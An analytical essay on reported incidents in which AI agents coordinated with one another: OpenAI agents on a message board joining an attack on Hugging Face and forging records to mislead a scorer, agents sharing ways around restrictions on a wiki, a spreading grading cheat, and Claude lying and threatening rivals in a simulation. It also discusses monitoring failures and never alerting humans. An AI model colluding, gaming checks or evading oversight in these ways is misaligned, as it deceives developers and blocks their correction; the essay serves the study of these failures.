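METR describes one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that an account had uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face and inferred that another agent probably controlled the account and was trying to reach hidden data. It decided this was malicious and stayed away. The agent was right about what its peer was doing, but it didn't report the peer to a human.

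More often, agents objected to a particular method. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent refused consent because the email would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into helping. The first agent dropped the idea. Neither agent questioned the attack as a whole in this exchange.

Agents also worried about who was writing each message, since anyone on the board could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which let others check that the same agent had written them but didn't reveal that agent's motives. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

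In another case, an agent found that someone had changed shared files after it had asked everyone to leave them alone. METR paraphrases the agent as concluding that someone reckless or malign had made the change. The agent first restored the files and told the others to stop, which was sensible whether the person was reckless or malign.

#### Nobody told a human

METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. It found between three and six, but none did. One thought its task didn't include reporting that passwords were exposed. Others assumed they had no way to report anything, without looking for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

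The transcripts were so long that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, which is a caveat to these findings because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One described an agent that had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, but its summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy to review the case, that copy suggested the behaviour was less worrying because the agents on the board had approved it. The readers were also judging another agent's motives, and in at least this case they were too charitable.

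The transcripts also weren't completely reliable. Agents looking for ways to mislead the scorer had created false records of an agent's actions in at least 96 of them. The false records METR found were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

### Messages on a public wiki

The Hugging Face attack wasn't the first time agents had set up a message board. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, summarises a report by researchers who found 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on an obscure German wiki in mid-June 2026. The agents were apparently looking up information on the web for a task and weren't supposed to write anything there. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions.

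The researchers attribute the agents to OpenAI because the agents identified themselves that way, and they infer the task from the posts. They report that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and they think OpenAI probably caused the drop. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", which supports the identification but doesn't confirm the task or the cause of the drop.

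The wiki gave agents even less information about one another than the board did in the Hugging Face case. A request for an answer would have looked the same whether it came from an agent with the same task or from anyone else who could write to the wiki. In Clark's summary, the agents answer such requests and build on one another's work, and none of them asks who is behind a post. But an agent that distrusted the posts might have left without writing anything, so we can't tell from the wiki how many agents had doubts.

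### Strangers who gave orders

An agent can also misjudge a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, the trial with email and Discord, researchers were friendly in some interactions with the agents and hostile in others. The study details eleven cases. The failures included obeying people who were not the agents' owners and had no authority over them, and disclosing sensitive information.

An agent may obey a stranger without misreading the stranger's motives. It might believe that the stranger speaks for its owner, or it might recognize the stranger's motives and comply anyway. It might also treat every request as an instruction, as some agents on the OpenAI board may have done. Asking the agent, before it acts, who sent the request and what the sender wants would help distinguish these explanations.

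The researchers set out to find failures and chose eleven cases to illustrate them. The cases show that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often an ordinary stranger would succeed.

### Whether copies go wrong together

The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have acquired a bad aim in a particular situation. Anderson argues that many accounts of AI risk overlook this danger because they often imagine an agent that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. He thinks that when one copy of a model acquires a bad aim, others are likely to follow. An idea could spread from agent to agent, or many copies could come across the same misleading feature in a shared environment, such as a company's code. If so, evidence that a model has no persistent hidden goal would not rule out this danger, because a whole group of copies could still acquire a bad aim at the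 same time. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

The timing of the attack is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the agents were copying one another. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and that the share then rose quickly to more than 90%. Suppose each of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack had a 90% chance of joining once an attack became possible, whatever the others did. About 480 would have joined. The total could have been just as high if they had all followed a few leaders. The difference would become clear only over many similar incidents. The number joining would stay nearly the same each time if the agents acted independently, but might swing between nearly all and almost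 none if they followed one another.

Anderson himself points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have helped them justify what they were doing. He also notes that researchers studying how bad ideas spread between agents found the spread easy to prevent at present, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. The DeepMind experiment also gives reason for caution, because its agents were copies too, yet most of those that noticed the cheating refused to join in.

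Anderson also argues that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, because it is more likely to need help. If he is right, agents on an unauthorised board aren't a random sample, and an observer that finds such a board should start with a higher prior for a hidden goal than it would elsewhere. The Hugging Face case only partly supports this, because the agents looked for help when they got stuck but stayed focused on the modest goal of passing a test.

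Training agents to be less trusting could cause other problems. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to other training specific to business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

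### The case for open channels

Paglieri and colleagues respond to the cheating in their experiment by arguing for more open communication between agents. Developers could fix each flaw in a grading program, but they would always have another to fix. The library and messages that spread the cheat also allowed 24 agents to discover it and organise against it. Agents without an official channel may build their own, as OpenAI's agents did. Paglieri and colleagues therefore recommend channels that both people and other agents can audit. Drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, they also propose graduated penalties, ways to settle disputes and a role for agents in setting the rules.

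The whistleblowers failed, but they had no way to remove fake proofs from the library, challenge a claim or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. As tbreak reports, Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". In other words, they think the agents were willing to uphold the rules but lacked the tools.

Giving agents those tools would make it more important that they judge one another correctly. The power to remove proofs could have let a whistleblower stop the cheating, but it could also have let an exploiter remove honest work. A well-meaning agent could also do harm if it was wrong about its peers, as the agents in the shared codebase were. In the DeepMind experiment, though, anyone could check whether a proof was genuine without knowing why its author had submitted it. Penalties would probably work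 best where evidence can be checked without knowing an agent's motives.

The open library also helped the cheating spread. According to The Next Web, the paper holds that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Some cheating would probably have happened anyway, because one agent found the flaw without help. But many of the others learned the method from the library, and without it each would have had to find the flaw itself. DeepMind could test this by delaying new proofs for an hour, or by letting agents report a suspicious proof before others can copy it.

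An open channel is also useless if nobody watches it. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrote their messages in abbreviated but mostly readable English. Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally turned off its monitoring systems for these evaluations, and that it had wiped an earlier message board without noticing it. DeepMind's agents wrote to an official channel for complaints, but no one was reading it. In both cases, a person who read the messages while the agents were running could have learned what was going on without a probe or a collusion detector.

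### Why the agents behaved so differently

Paglieri and colleagues contrast their whistleblowers with the lack of dissent in groups that used hidden channels. But the two best-documented cases differ in many ways besides whether the channels were open, so they don't establish that open channels encourage agents to speak up.

| | DeepMind's agents | OpenAI's agents on the message board |
|---|---|---|
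| Main model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | An unreleased research model |
| How the group formed | DeepMind chose all 100 | Agents found the board themselves, often while looking for a way to cheat |
| Honest success | Possible for at least 37 of the 71 problems | Often impossible |
| Official way to complain | Yes, though nobody read the complaints during the run | None that the agents noticed |
| Response to wrongdoing | 24 agents objected or complained | A few limited or refused their own part, and none alerted a human |

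Any of these differences could explain the result, but the second may be especially important. About 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents used the board, and an agent not inclined to cheat would probably never have found it, so the agents most likely to object may have been missing from the start. In the DeepMind experiment, honest agents had to share a library with the cheats.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. For example, they could give only some groups of agents a clearly marked way to contact a person. To test whether agents join an attack because their peers have joined, researchers could show fresh copies the same opportunity with and without messages about what the others were doing. These tests may no longer be possible for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the model and restricted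 access to it, even for its own researchers.

The agents' own explanations don't settle the question either. An agent that writes "peers doing it" may be giving its real reason, or it may be justifying a decision it had already made to continue. Training could also have caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause. Answering those questions could take weeks or months, and METR's own inquiry into the attack didn't cover them.

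It is even harder to say how common such behaviour is. METR found 3 to 6 agents in about 1,300 transcripts that considered alerting a human, less than 0.5%. That rate covers only OpenAI agents that had used the board, and the AI readers may have missed some. DeepMind's figure of 24 in 100 has a clearer denominator, and the paper reports a similar split in independent runs. But those runs used the same kind of task, so although the result is repeatable under those conditions, they don't show that a quarter of agents would object elsewhere.

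Incidents also become public only if someone notices and reports them. The public is unlikely to hear about agents that quietly refuse a suspicious request, or about agents that help a peer with a hidden goal and never get caught. A count of known incidents leaves out both groups, so it could overstate or understate how often agents misjudge their peers. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to sample ordinary interactions at random, including those in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.
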